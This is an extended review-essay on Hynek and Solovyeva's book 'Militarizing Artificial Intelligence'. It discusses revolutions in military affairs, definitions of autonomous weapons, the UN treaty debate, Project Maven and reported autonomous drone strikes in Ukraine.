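# Militarizing Artificial Intelligence (2022) by Nik Hynek and Anzhelika Solovyeva

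## The book, its authors and its reception

*Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a monograph by Nik Hynek and Anzhelika Solovyeva, two security scholars at Charles University in Prague. It covers how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and the international dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person directing each attack. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", a phrase Hynek and Solovyeva consider emotive and misleading. Part of the book is about how that imagery affects the debate.

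Routledge published Hynek and Solovyeva's book in July 2022 as an e-book and a hardback. The paperback followed on 29 January 2024, in the series Routledge Studies in Conflict, Security and Technology. The publisher's catalogue page gives the copyright year as 2023, so references may date the book to 2022 or 2023. It has 194 pages, with an introduction, six chapters in two parts and a conclusion.

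In Part I, Hynek and Solovyeva ask whether AI amounts to a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), strategists' term for a deep change in how wars are fought. In Chapter 1, they review existing theories of such revolutions and consider whether AI fits them. In Chapter 2, they criticize the usual accounts of revolutionary technologies and describe the autonomous weapon as a "multi-layered composite system", meaning a combination of technologies rather than a single invention. Chapter 3 traces the militarization of AI in the United States, Russia and China.

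Part II covers how power works in the dispute over banning autonomous weapons, which sets the great powers' spending against a movement of advocacy groups and scientists. Chapter 4 sets out the dilemmas these weapons raise. Chapter 5 argues that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has "over-securitized" them, meaning that it has made them seem a more urgent threat than expert debate supports. Chapter 6 analyses the kinds of power different actors have over regulation. Chapters 3 and 6 are the longest, at about 35 pages each.

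The publisher describes this second part as an impartial analysis. The chapter titles give some reason to be cautious about that claim, because "over-securitizing" is a criticism of the campaigners, and no title contains a comparable criticism of the states that oppose a ban.

The opening of chapter 1 is free to read online, as are articles by the authors on the subjects of chapters 4, 5 and 6. The arguments of chapters 2 and 3 are public only in outline, in the publisher's description and in chapter 1's preview of chapter 2.

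Hynek is a professor of security studies and leads an interdisciplinary research centre at Charles University on the "Human-Machine Nexus" and its implications for the international order. Solovyeva lectures in strategic studies in the same department. Their previous joint book, *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020), dealt with efforts to restrict weapons because of the suffering they cause. The campaign against autonomous weapons belongs to that tradition. Part II therefore continues their earlier work, while Part I turns to the theory of military change.

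Hynek and Solovyeva have also written shorter pieces on autonomous weapons. *Operations of Power in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article in *AI & Society*, examines how weaponized AI becomes embedded in ethics and law while states resist a ban. It shares its subject and most of its title with chapter 6 of the book. Solovyeva and Hynek's encyclopedia entry, *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, covers the definition of these weapons, their military usefulness, and the legal and moral questions around them.

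### Basic terms

At the start of chapter 1, Hynek and Solovyeva call artificial intelligence an "umbrella term" for technologies that let machines mimic human abilities, and they add that AI does not exist in a complete form. Their list includes machine learning (in which a program derives its rules from data), artificial neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, language processing and the fusion of data from several sensors. Armed forces can use these techniques in weapons, battlefield networks, reconnaissance, logistics and war games, and the authors group all of these uses under the label "AI-RMA".

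Part I of the book covers everything from supply to war gaming, while Part II covers only autonomous weapons. Evidence that AI has transformed military logistics would therefore have little bearing on whether to ban those weapons, and a treaty on them would not affect most of what the authors include in the AI-RMA.

Many governments, international bodies and campaigners share a broad definition of an autonomous weapons system (AWS). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take as the model the US Department of Defense's wording, which describes a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if an operator watches it and can override it, as long as it needs no further input to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts weapons that are autonomous in their "critical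 functions" of selecting and engaging targets. A drone that flies itself to an area but waits for a person to choose the target and release the missile is not an AWS under either definition.

Neither definition mentions AI, so a purely mechanical device can qualify. Lundgren and Wood note that landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, all do. On this reading, armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades. The two philosophers think the wording is too broad, because it would also cover a trained combat dog and even an individual soldier.

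Other definitions are much stricter. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition appears to serve a political aim and covers too few systems to be useful. They object similarly to definitions that require a weapon to keep learning while in use. Such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the tests and reviews required before fielding, so anyone who adopts such a definition has decided the debate against autonomous weapons in advance.

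The choice of definition thus decides in good part what a ban would prohibit. Hynek and Solovyeva's own definition is narrower than the Pentagon's.

Governments have moved somewhat closer to agreement since the book appeared. In 2026 the United Nations expert group on the subject agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. It largely follows the American wording but adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well. Debris from a missile interception can kill people on the ground, so a system built only to destroy missiles would meet the definition. They think there is still no broadly agreed definition.

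That expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that prohibits or restricts conventional weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty in Geneva for more than ten years. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want.

According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the most recent review conference, in November 2026, from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The dispute that Hynek and Solovyeva analysed in 2022 is therefore still open.

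The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now also called Stop Killer Robots, dates from 2012. Reuters, in Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), describes it as a coalition of non-governmental organisations opposed to lethal autonomous weapons. It lobbies governments, monitors their positions and recruits member organisations worldwide. Its website invites visitors to sign a petition for a treaty banning killer robots, and describes the campaign's policy as a call for new international law "to ensure human control over force". These demands differ slightly, because a treaty could require human control over the use of force and still permit some of the weapons that fit the Pentagon's definition, such as a missile interceptor under close supervision.

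### Reception

Searches in English and Czech found no review of the book in journals of security studies, strategic studies or arms control. The searches did not cover every journal's own archive, so a review may exist.

Journals do review books of this kind. Global Policy's *Book Review* of Denise Garcia's *The AI Military Race* (2023) calls that work a valuable contribution to a growing literature. Garcia argues that building international norms for military AI is urgent, whereas Hynek and Solovyeva warn against overstating the urgency, and a reviewer could usefully have compared the two books. The *Czech Military Review*, published in the authors' country, also prints book reviews, including Eichler's *Review of the Author´s Monography* (2026), on a work by Petr Rožňák.

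The searches also did not confirm any work that cites the book itself. The authors' articles have had some use, and they are easy to mistake for the book because the articles and chapters overlap closely in subject and title.

The clearest case is *In Corporate We Trust* (Vincent, 2023), a master's thesis at Central European University in Vienna that appeared about a year after the book. Vincent starts from the *AI & Society* article and asks what power civilian technology companies have over autonomous weapons. One section is about whether autonomous weapons are the next revolution in military affairs, which is close to the question of the book's first part. Yet the only work by Hynek and Solovyeva in the bibliography is the article.

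Both the article and the thesis use a scheme that the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall published in 2005. It divides power into four kinds:

- compulsory power, where one actor directly shapes what another does
- institutional power, where actors affect each other at a distance, through the workings of an institution
- structural power, where the relation between actors determines what each can do and what each wants
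- productive power, where shared knowledge and ways of speaking determine who the actors are and what they can do.

According to Vincent, Hynek and Solovyeva discuss technology companies under the compulsory and structural headings and do not rate them highly. They find the ethical positions of American companies inconsistent and doubt that Russian and Chinese companies can act outside the limits set by the state. Vincent responds that the article focuses more on what the companies say they believe than on what they can do, and that the sector is more powerful than the authors imply.

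Vincent argues that the largest technology companies have compulsory power because they can stay profitable without military contracts, so a united refusal could, at least in principle, halt or slow a weapons project. Vincent cites Google's reluctance to work on some Pentagon contracts, and pledges by SoftBank in Japan and VisionLabs in the Netherlands not to make lethal autonomous weapons. The thesis's evidence for structural power is that the companies are economically large and that defence establishments increasingly consult them and bring them into projects.

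Productive power comes from reputation. Many people regard technology companies as more competent than governments, and campaigners have been eager for the companies' endorsement. In 2017 more than a hundred leaders of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter to the CCW that warned of a "third revolution in warfare". Vincent finds only institutional power hardly relevant, because companies are not major players at meetings such as the CCW's.

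Some of this evidence is thin. Vincent supports the claim about productive power partly with cases in which Musk's conduct or tweets moved share prices overnight, which suggests influence over investors but is weak evidence of influence over weapons policy. Vincent also addresses an objection based on earlier research. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, who mapped autonomy in weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that many civilian technologies need substantial modification before armed forces can use them. That would limit what civilian companies can offer or withhold. Vincent answers that the Pentagon now often pays such companies to build systems for military use from the start. This is a fair reply for the United States, and the practice does make the Pentagon more dependent on its suppliers, but it also gives them a larger financial stake in agreeing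 to military work.

On ethical grounds, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud-computing contract. It later accepted a share of the contract that succeeded JEDI, although some of its employees objected. Vincent reports these decisions, observes that other companies typically compete for the work when one withdraws, and concludes that the companies are "reluctant moral leaders at best, and manipulative opportunists at worst".

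Companies seldom use their power to refuse, and their competitors can cancel out a refusal, so this power is hard to distinguish from the modest role that Hynek and Solovyeva gave them. Vincent's argument is also mainly about American companies, and Vincent accepts in the thesis that state control may be harder to escape in Russia and China. The argument therefore leaves Hynek and Solovyeva's view of companies largely intact for two of the three countries that the book studies.

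## Whether AI is a revolution in military affairs

The phrase "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) has Soviet roots. In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet military thinkers wrote of "military-technical revolutions". According to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), they distinguished three: mechanisation, nuclear weapons and information technology. Strategists who use the later term, RMA, give more weight to doctrine and organization and less to technology.

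Hynek and Solovyeva open chapter 1 by reporting, without endorsing it, the common claim that AI is about to bring a new RMA. They want to find out whether existing theory can make sense of AI and to bring that theory closer to reality. They admit that strategists have never agreed on a definition of an RMA, but they think the concept remains usable because the definitions often differ only in degree.

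### What drives a revolution

*Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* surveys theorists who all accept that technology alone does not transform war, but who disagree about how much it matters. Andrew Krepinevich treats it as a necessary condition. Others hold that it usually or often drives change. Richard Hundley and Michael Horowitz think it does so only sometimes, and Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox think it is rarely decisive.

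Hynek and Solovyeva sort this literature into two groups. Technology-centred theorists, among them Krepinevich and Hundley, look for technological change, operational innovation and organizational adaptation together. *How Will Emerging Technological Revolutions Including Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Autonomous Systems …*, an Australian Army journal article that began as a British staff-course essay, gives an example in which one of these was missing. In the Second World War, advanced American heavy bombers flew daylight raids with disastrous results because commanders had not yet combined them with long-range escort fighters. On this approach, an assessment of AI has to cover doctrine, units and training as well as software.

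Society-centred theorists give technology a marginal role. For Knox and Murray, a great military revolution transforms society, the state and military organization at once, and RMAs are smaller changes that accompany or follow it. Clifford Rogers, by contrast, treats an RMA as a change in how war is fought, and calls it a full military revolution only if it also has very wide social, economic and political effects. Colin Gray lists technology as just one of six contexts that shape revolutionary change, alongside strategy, politics, economics, geography, and society and culture.

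These differences affect whether AI counts as a revolution. An analyst following Krepinevich could conclude that it does from changes within the armed forces alone. Someone following Knox and Murray would first have to show that AI is remaking states and societies, then treat the military changes as one consequence.

Hynek and Solovyeva conclude that the literature on revolutions in military affairs "raises more questions than it answers". It offers no integrated account of how revolutions begin, what they involve or how their causes interact. This criticism is fair, although their own grouping of scholars is loose in places. For example, they place Hundley both among the sceptics about technology's influence and in the group that takes technology seriously.

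### How to recognise a revolution

Most of the theorists agree that a revolution changes the character of war, meaning how people fight, but not its nature. War remains organized violence for political ends, full of chance and confusion. Hynek and Solovyeva find no agreement on how to tell that a revolution has taken place.

Eliot Cohen at first looked for changes in forms of combat, military organization, command and the balance of power. His later, simpler test is whether forces, battles and outcomes look fundamentally different. Rogers asks how easily forces that have taken part in the revolution defeat those that have not. Martin van Creveld's long list of changes includes the causes of war and the relationship between armies and societies.

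Hynek and Solovyeva add that scholars rarely study failed or incomplete revolutions, which creates a risk of false positives. Suppose that every successful revolution began with a promising invention, rising spending and excited officers. Failed revolutions may have begun the same way. AI now shows all three signs, but without studying the failures, nobody can say how well these signs predict a successful revolution.

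Solovyeva and Hynek were less careful in *Going Beyond the "Killer Robots" Debate* (2018), which stated that a robotic RMA was "currently underway" and ranked it after gunpowder and nuclear bombs. On the same page, they wrote that fully autonomous robot weapons did not yet exist. The publisher's description of the 2022 book also treats the question of chapter 1 as settled, referring to "the new global revolution in military affairs".

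### Autonomous weapons as composite systems

Chapter 2 describes the autonomous weapon as a multi-layered composite system, which is also a claim about the pace of change. According to the publisher's summary, such weapons involve a "complex, non-linear interplay between evolutionary and revolutionary dynamics".

An armed drone can illustrate this, though the example is not from the book. The drone has an airframe, a camera, a radio link, a weapon and flight software. Engineers add a program that recognises vehicles in the video. The operator finds targets sooner but does the same job as before, so the change is evolutionary. The engineers then connect the program to the flight controls and the weapon. The drone can now finish an attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and one person can send out dozens. Jamming becomes much less useful to the defender, and the attacker may need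 fewer pilots and a different kind of unit. Each part is a modest improvement on something older, but together they could change how both sides fight. The process is non-linear because the recognition program had little effect until the engineers connected it to the flight controls and the weapon.

Past forecasts give this approach some support. The Australian staff-course article describes a study from 2000 that rated 29 military technologies and predicted revolutionary change over the next 20 years in only two, computer hardware and software. In 2018 the study's author judged the prediction about computers correct, but said that robotics, including drones, should also have been listed as revolutionary. Drones depend on advances in computing, so rating technologies one by one made it easy to miss what they would do in combination. The article also notes that AI has no physical effect on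 the battlefield by itself and works by improving other equipment.

The idea of composite systems does not by itself set AI apart from earlier military technology, since tanks also combined an engine, tracks, armour, a gun and eventually a radio. The idea also fits almost any evidence, because if evolution and revolution can be present in the same weapon, both slow and sudden change agree with the theory. To make it testable, Hynek and Solovyeva would need to specify how much change in which layers amounts to a revolution, which is close to the question on which they found earlier theorists divided.

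### The United States, Russia and China

Later work by other researchers shows how differently the three countries of chapter 3 approach military AI.

Puranen and Kukkola compared Chinese and Russian writing on AI and war published between January 2014 and October 2024, mostly in military journals and academic studies. They looked for each country's "paradigm of warfare", a shared understanding of what war is like and which weapons and methods win it. Both countries inherited the Marxist belief that warfare changes with material conditions, so their strategists readily expect a new technology to bring a new kind of war.

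China's military and Communist Party leadership officially define the prevailing "form of warfare". The current form is "informatised" warfare, which centres on information networks and precision weapons. In its military strategies of 2015 and 2019, China envisages a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, but China has published no strategic document specifically on military AI.

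Russian debate is more varied. Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, and its defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022. Yet before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many Russian theorists expected information and psychological operations to matter more than armed force. Puranen and Kukkola find that the war has turned attention back to winning large conventional wars, at least for now.

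In a 2024 book, Solovyeva returned to the Russian case and described Russian military innovation as largely reactive. A symmetric response to Western technology means building something similar, while an asymmetric response means finding a different and often cheaper way to cancel the advantage. The research institute Chatham House agrees only in part, finding that Russia also experiments in directions unrelated to outmatching Western systems and may develop new weapons that way. It therefore advises Western governments against building a countermeasure to every Russian technology, including hypersonic gliders. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice because an asymmetric response does not resemble the Western weapon it counters, so an outsider may mistake it for an independent invention.

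For the United States, the clearest recent evidence is the Pentagon's latest budget request. It includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). These categories are broad, and a remotely operated drone may contain little AI.

Governments also disagree about whether the revolution has arrived. According to the staff-course article, Russia and China hold that the new technologies have already produced a form of RMA, while Western states rarely say so. The article dismisses the Russian claim as a misunderstanding of the term and partly as advertising for Russian weapons. That may be right, but Puranen and Kukkola offer another explanation, that states interpret the same battlefield through different traditions. If so, official statements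 are poor evidence for or against an AI-RMA in any of the three countries.

### Strategy and international order

Cohen's early test included the balance of power, which Solovyeva and Hynek addressed in their 2018 article. They set out six dilemmas about autonomous weapons, the fifth of which concerns strategy, and presented the arguments on both sides of each.

Opponents' first fear is that a state could lose control of its own war. Machines that decide faster than people can follow might start or escalate fighting without orders. The machines would also be poor at judging human goals, which are hard to measure and change as a war goes on.

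The opponents' other arguments concern the international system:

- Autonomous weapons need no rare raw materials, so they could spread quickly, including to terrorists and criminal cartels.
- Leaders who risk machines instead of soldiers may go to war more readily, and their public may stop paying attention.
- Two fast defensive systems could react to each other and begin a war by accident, before anyone had time to check whether an attack was real.
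- A country facing robots it cannot match may retaliate against civilians or seek nuclear or biological weapons.
- Machines cannot conduct the diplomacy and build the relationships that a lasting peace requires.

Supporters reply that these weapons will assist human forces, so humans will still decide strategy. Leaders may even gain more control, because soldiers sometimes depart from orders and machines do what their programmers specified. One soldier could direct the work of many, and a weapon that needs no constant radio link keeps working when the enemy jams communications. More accurate weapons might also reduce deaths and destruction. The most ambitious claim is that wars between robots would cost only money and that states would eventually see no point in them.

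Several of these arguments rest on the same facts. Both sides expect fewer deaths among the soldiers of the state that uses the weapons. Opponents say this will make war too easy to start, while supporters list the removal of "democratic resistance" to military deployment as an advantage. It is an advantage only if the public was wrong to resist, which doesn't depend on the technology. Similarly, a machine's inability to understand human motives is presented both as a danger and as a way to overcome the cultural causes of war.

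The hope for robot-only wars is the weakest of the supporters' claims, and Solovyeva and Hynek call it highly debated. Such wars would require both sides to have comparable machines and the loser to give up once its machines are gone, but a government fighting for its survival would still have soldiers to send.

### King's objection and the wartime evidence

The military sociologist Anthony King rejects much of this debate's premise, arguing in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that AI mainly helps people process information and is not about to take over strategy or combat. Nimra Javed, who reviewed the book for Australian Outlook, summarises his supporting cases, which include the American Project Maven, the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, and Task Force Dragon, which supported Ukraine. In each, King finds that AI made targeting faster and more precise while people stayed in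 charge.

King also objects to how other writers use evidence from simulations. In a 2020 American trial, an AI program beat a human fighter pilot 5–0. But the program had perfect information about its opponent's position, and it favoured head-on attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots to practise. Real combat adds weather, broken equipment and enemies who behave unexpectedly. King therefore prefers to study what armed forces have already done with AI, mainly in the United States, Britain and Israel.

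This is a strong argument against the claim that war is about to become automatic. It is weaker against the idea of an AI-RMA, because that label also covers support work such as logistics, where AI can matter a great deal without replacing anyone. King's main finding is that armed forces are reorganizing around AI. They are changing their headquarters and bringing technology companies' staff into operations, in what King calls a "military-tech complex". Technology-centred theorists count such organizational change as one requirement for a revolution.

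Project Maven shows how far the change has gone. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to analyse drone video. According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, which Kraus reviews, special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. The software later became somewhat more helpful, and during one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

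After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets for Ukraine. Staff called them "points of interest" to avoid suggesting that the United States was itself at war with Russia. The corps sent Ukraine 70 of them on some days and 267 on its busiest day. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Maven's software reportedly supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president.

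People still approve Maven's suggestions, which fits King's argument, but the approval can be cursory. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This account suggests that "assisting human judgement" covers a wide range of practices, including some in which the human contributes little. General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated", though this is only a forecast.

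The staff-course article concludes that the use of AI in Ukraine and Israel has been evolutionary and that no RMA has yet occurred, because older weapons are not obsolete and armed forces have not made the wider changes that a revolution requires. Obsolescence is a demanding test, since historians speak of a gunpowder revolution even though European armies kept their pikes for generations after they adopted firearms.

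Rogers's test gives no clear answer either. Both sides in Ukraine use drones and AI, so the war does not set a force with the technology against one without it. The United States was far stronger than Iran or Venezuela long before Maven existed, so its operations there cannot show how much the software added. Krepinevich's and Hundley's three requisites are easier to apply. The United States has the technology and has begun to reorganize around it. The evidence for a new way of operating is weaker. Maven greatly speeds up the search for targets, but in Ukraine the strikes that followed often used guided rocket artillery, which armies had before the project began.

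## Autonomy and human control in weapons

Project Maven's software suggests targets, and people decide whether to strike them. Other weapons, from landmines to drones with image-recognition software, attack without such a decision. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) offered a way to classify these weapons in *When stigmatization does not work*. The article appeared in *AI & Society* six months after the book and covers the same subject as chapter 5.

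### The spectrum of autonomy

Solovyeva and Hynek classify weapons along two axes. One is how much of the "kill chain" (detecting, tracking and engaging a target) a weapon completes alone. An American Predator or Reaper drone may navigate by itself, but an operator decides when and at what to fire, so its autonomy only supports the attack. Other weapons can complete the attack unaided. Solovyeva and Hynek divide these into weapons meant for use against objects, whose attacks they call "non-lethal", and weapons that can also attack people.

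The other axis is what determines the weapon's behaviour. A scripted weapon carries out a plan that people fixed in advance, which can be mechanical or digital. A weapon at the far end uses AI to respond to its surroundings based on patterns learned from data, and may adjust its behaviour with experience.

| Weapon | What it can attack unaided | Script or learning | Reasons for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
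| Anti-personnel landmine | People | Script | Pressure sets it off, and people choose where to lay it |
| Patriot missile-defence battery | Objects | Script | It stays in one place, works within tight preset limits and defends against inanimate targets |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone | Objects | Script | It can circle for hours before diving on an enemy radar, but people choose the search area and set the parameters |
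| SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun | People | Script | It treats any person it detects in the demilitarized zone as a target, but its autonomous mode is optional and people supervise it by camera |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone | People, if reports are right | Learning | It reportedly hunted down a person in Libya with no operator in control |

The SGR-A1's placement depends heavily on where the gun stands. It reportedly uses movement detectors and thermal imaging to find human-sized shapes. Since nobody may enter the Korean demilitarized zone, Hynek and Solovyeva reason that the gun encounters only legitimate targets there. In a city street, where it would encounter civilians, the same gun would be far more dangerous even though its script would be no more complex. A weapon's position on the two axes is therefore a poor guide to the harm it may do.

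The Kargu-2 is the only weapon in the table with a disputed record. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that weapons of this kind in Libya "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. News outlets took this to mean that a drone had hunted down a person on its own in March 2020. The manufacturer, STM, denies that the drone can strike autonomously and says a human stays in the loop. The panel's sentence describes how the weapons were programmed and does not prove that one killed anyone in that mode.

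Solovyeva and Hynek leave the question open. They point out that investigators can hardly establish afterwards which mode a drone was in, and that manufacturers may play down a product's autonomy to avoid condemnation or exaggerate it to attract buyers.

### A narrow definition

Hynek and Solovyeva use this scheme to define an autonomous weapons system as one that can "select" a human target, "decide" to engage it and carry out the attack without a human interface. They put the two verbs in quotation marks because people train the software to do both. They illustrate this with an early program that learned to find tanks from 50 aerial photographs with tanks and 50 without, and then did better than expected on 100 new ones.

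Of the five weapons in the table, only the Kargu-2 could meet this definition, and only if the reports are accurate. The Pentagon's broader definition requires neither AI nor a human target, so all five weapons fit it, at least in their autonomous modes. The narrow definition also leaves out most military AI, such as the software that merges sensor data for F-35 fighter pilots. Solovyeva and Hynek stress this because commentators often treat the race for military AI as a race for killer robots.

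Hynek and Solovyeva's definition isolates the case that people find most troubling, in which a machine picks out a person to kill. The word "human" is the difficulty, because attacks on objects can also kill people. A radar may have a crew, and a missile aimed at a truck usually kills the driver. *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* partly concedes this when it notes that anti-aircraft systems such as the Russian S-300 can be lethal if the aircraft has a pilot. If lethality depends on who happens to be inside or beside the target, the line between attacking objects and attacking people depends partly on chance.

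### Predictability

In their 2018 article on the subject of the book's chapter 4, Solovyeva and Hynek put predictability first among their six dilemmas because it underlies much of the rest.

Opponents say programmers must choose between two bad options. If they write fixed rules, the weapon can act only on what they knew and imagined beforehand. It may fail to identify the information that matters, and its picture of the battlefield may be wrong because of dust, darkness or an explosion that has just changed the landscape. If they let the weapon learn, it can handle new situations, but its rules may change while it is in use, and nobody can confidently predict what it will learn. A superintelligent weapon might even overwrite the parts of its program that contain the laws of war, and in the opponents' worst case, humanity faces a "robot revolution".

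Opponents add several problems that affect any complex software:

- A weapon's program may run to millions of lines by teams of programmers, none of whom knows the whole, so errors can stay hidden until combat triggers them.
- Hackers can exploit those errors, and an enemy might turn the weapon on its owner's troops or on civilians.
- Machines can choose an action in nanoseconds, while a person needs at least hundreds of milliseconds, which leaves little time to intervene.
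- When two hostile machines meet, neither side knows the other's software, so no one can predict the outcome.

Supporters reply that these problems are not unique to autonomous weapons, since catapults also malfunctioned and militants have hacked remotely piloted Predator drones. Soldiers are unpredictable too, and a machine might remove some of that uncertainty. Supporters also argue that the machine would not act independently, because armed forces would deploy it under orders, within the same chain of command that limits human officers, and its programmers would have made its choices in advance.

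This last argument comes from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who wrote that a machine's behaviour "originates not in the machines themselves, but in the minds of their developers". Solovyeva and Hynek reported it in 2018 as part of the supporters' case, then adopted it as their own view in the 2023 article.

The claim is true in one sense. Developers choose the goal, the training data and the learning method, and all of the machine's purposes come from this process. But McFarland's phrase suggests that they also had the resulting behaviour in mind, and the tank-spotting program shows why they may not have. Nobody wrote down what a tank looks like. If all 50 tank photographs had been taken in shade, the program might have learned to detect shade, and it would then have marked a shaded bus as a tank. The developers would have caused that error by choosing the photographs, without ever having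 thought of the rule.

McFarland's argument helps to show that people remain responsible for what they build, but it doesn't answer the worry about prediction, which the 2018 article itself describes well. It is also hard to reconcile with Hynek and Solovyeva's own scheme. If all behaviour came from developers' minds in the full sense, a learning weapon would differ from a scripted one only in the length of its script, and the second axis would be redundant. Hynek and Solovyeva, though, call the boundary between automated and autonomous systems artificial and offer the axes only as an aid to thinking.

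An armed force can reduce the problem by stopping all learning before it issues the weapon. The software then responds the same way to the same input, which makes testing worthwhile, but battlefields keep producing inputs that nobody tested. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes for a related reason: learning systems respond to countless stimuli in their environment.

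### Humans and machines fighting together

Autonomous weapons will fight beside soldiers for a long time before replacing them, if they ever do. Opponents argue that this will expose soldiers to new kinds of danger. Leaders may start a war expecting machines to finish it, then have to send troops when the machines fail or the enemy adapts. In smaller operations, a unit that relies on a robot for part of its task is exposed if the robot breaks down. *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* links both dangers to automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much.

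Opponents also expect robots to cause problems within military units. A robot may cost from $100,000 to several million and carry valuable intelligence, so commanders might risk soldiers to recover it. Soldiers grow attached to robots and have sometimes been willing to risk their lives for them. A robot that cannot reliably tell friend from foe may fire on its own side, or refuse a legitimate order that conflicts with its programming. If a robot records everything, soldiers may trust each other less. It is still unclear how one force should control many robots and people at once.

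Supporters answer that protecting soldiers is the main reason to build these weapons. Machines can take over dull, dirty and dangerous work. They may also spare operators mental overload and psychological injury, including the trauma that leads some soldiers to suicide. Supporters add that exhausted and frightened people already cause friendly fire.

The supporters have the stronger argument about physical danger, provided that the machines work. They have less to say about over-reliance, which becomes more tempting as machines improve. The 2018 article includes no direct reply on that point, and researchers have since gathered evidence about it.

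### Dignity and law

The remaining two moral dilemmas concern the person who kills and the person who dies. Opponents of *dehumanized decisions* say that machines lack mercy, cannot judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, and would never disobey an immoral order. Supporters answer that people in combat also feel hatred and panic, which lead to war crimes, and that a machine reliably programmed to obey the law could not commit them deliberately. Opponents of *depersonalized enemies* object that an algorithm turns human beings into objects to process. Supporters reply that artillery and bombs already kill impersonally, and that it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a program aimed the weapon.

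Opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that machines can distinguish civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as humanitarian law requires. They foresee a "responsibility gap", in which either nobody or too many people could be blamed for an unlawful killing. Inspection is also a problem, because a state could alter the software within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Supporters would judge each weapon and each use of it separately, and assign responsibility to the people who programmed and launched it.

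### What the balance sheet can settle

Solovyeva and Hynek did not weight these arguments and said they wanted readers to reach their own positions. The format helps with that by making it harder to claim, for example, that only machines are unpredictable. But it is less neutral than it looks, because supporters reply to opponents in every dilemma and opponents never get to answer.

A list like this is not enough to decide whether to ban the weapons. Many of the supporters' replies are, in effect, that soldiers have the same faults, which is a good defense only if machines have them less often. Checking that requires error rates, which the article does not provide. Even perfect data would not resolve other disagreements. Suppose that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battles. Someone who wants the fewest deaths would have a strong reason to accept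 it, but someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill could accept the figures and would still reject the weapon.

### Attacks without an operator

In their 2023 article, Solovyeva and Hynek wrote that, according to open sources, a human operator "will remain in or at least on the loop". A person *in* the loop approves each attack, while a person *on* the loop watches and can intervene. Reports from Ukraine now contradict their claim, which bears on all the dilemmas.

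In the earlier of two cases, around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten drones that cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and became public only on 10 June 2026, in *New Scientist*. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, human-piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the losses were judged to include a truck and the deaths of "a couple of soldiers".

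Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. A drone maker also has a commercial interest in such a story. The warning in *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* about exaggeration and denial applies here.

The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, explains why Ukrainian experts believe it was fully autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones the experts examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars and held images of the terrain, along with code that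 showed what kinds of object the software would attack.

An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and choose its final target there on its own. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone did not reach them because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

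Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. But reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures.

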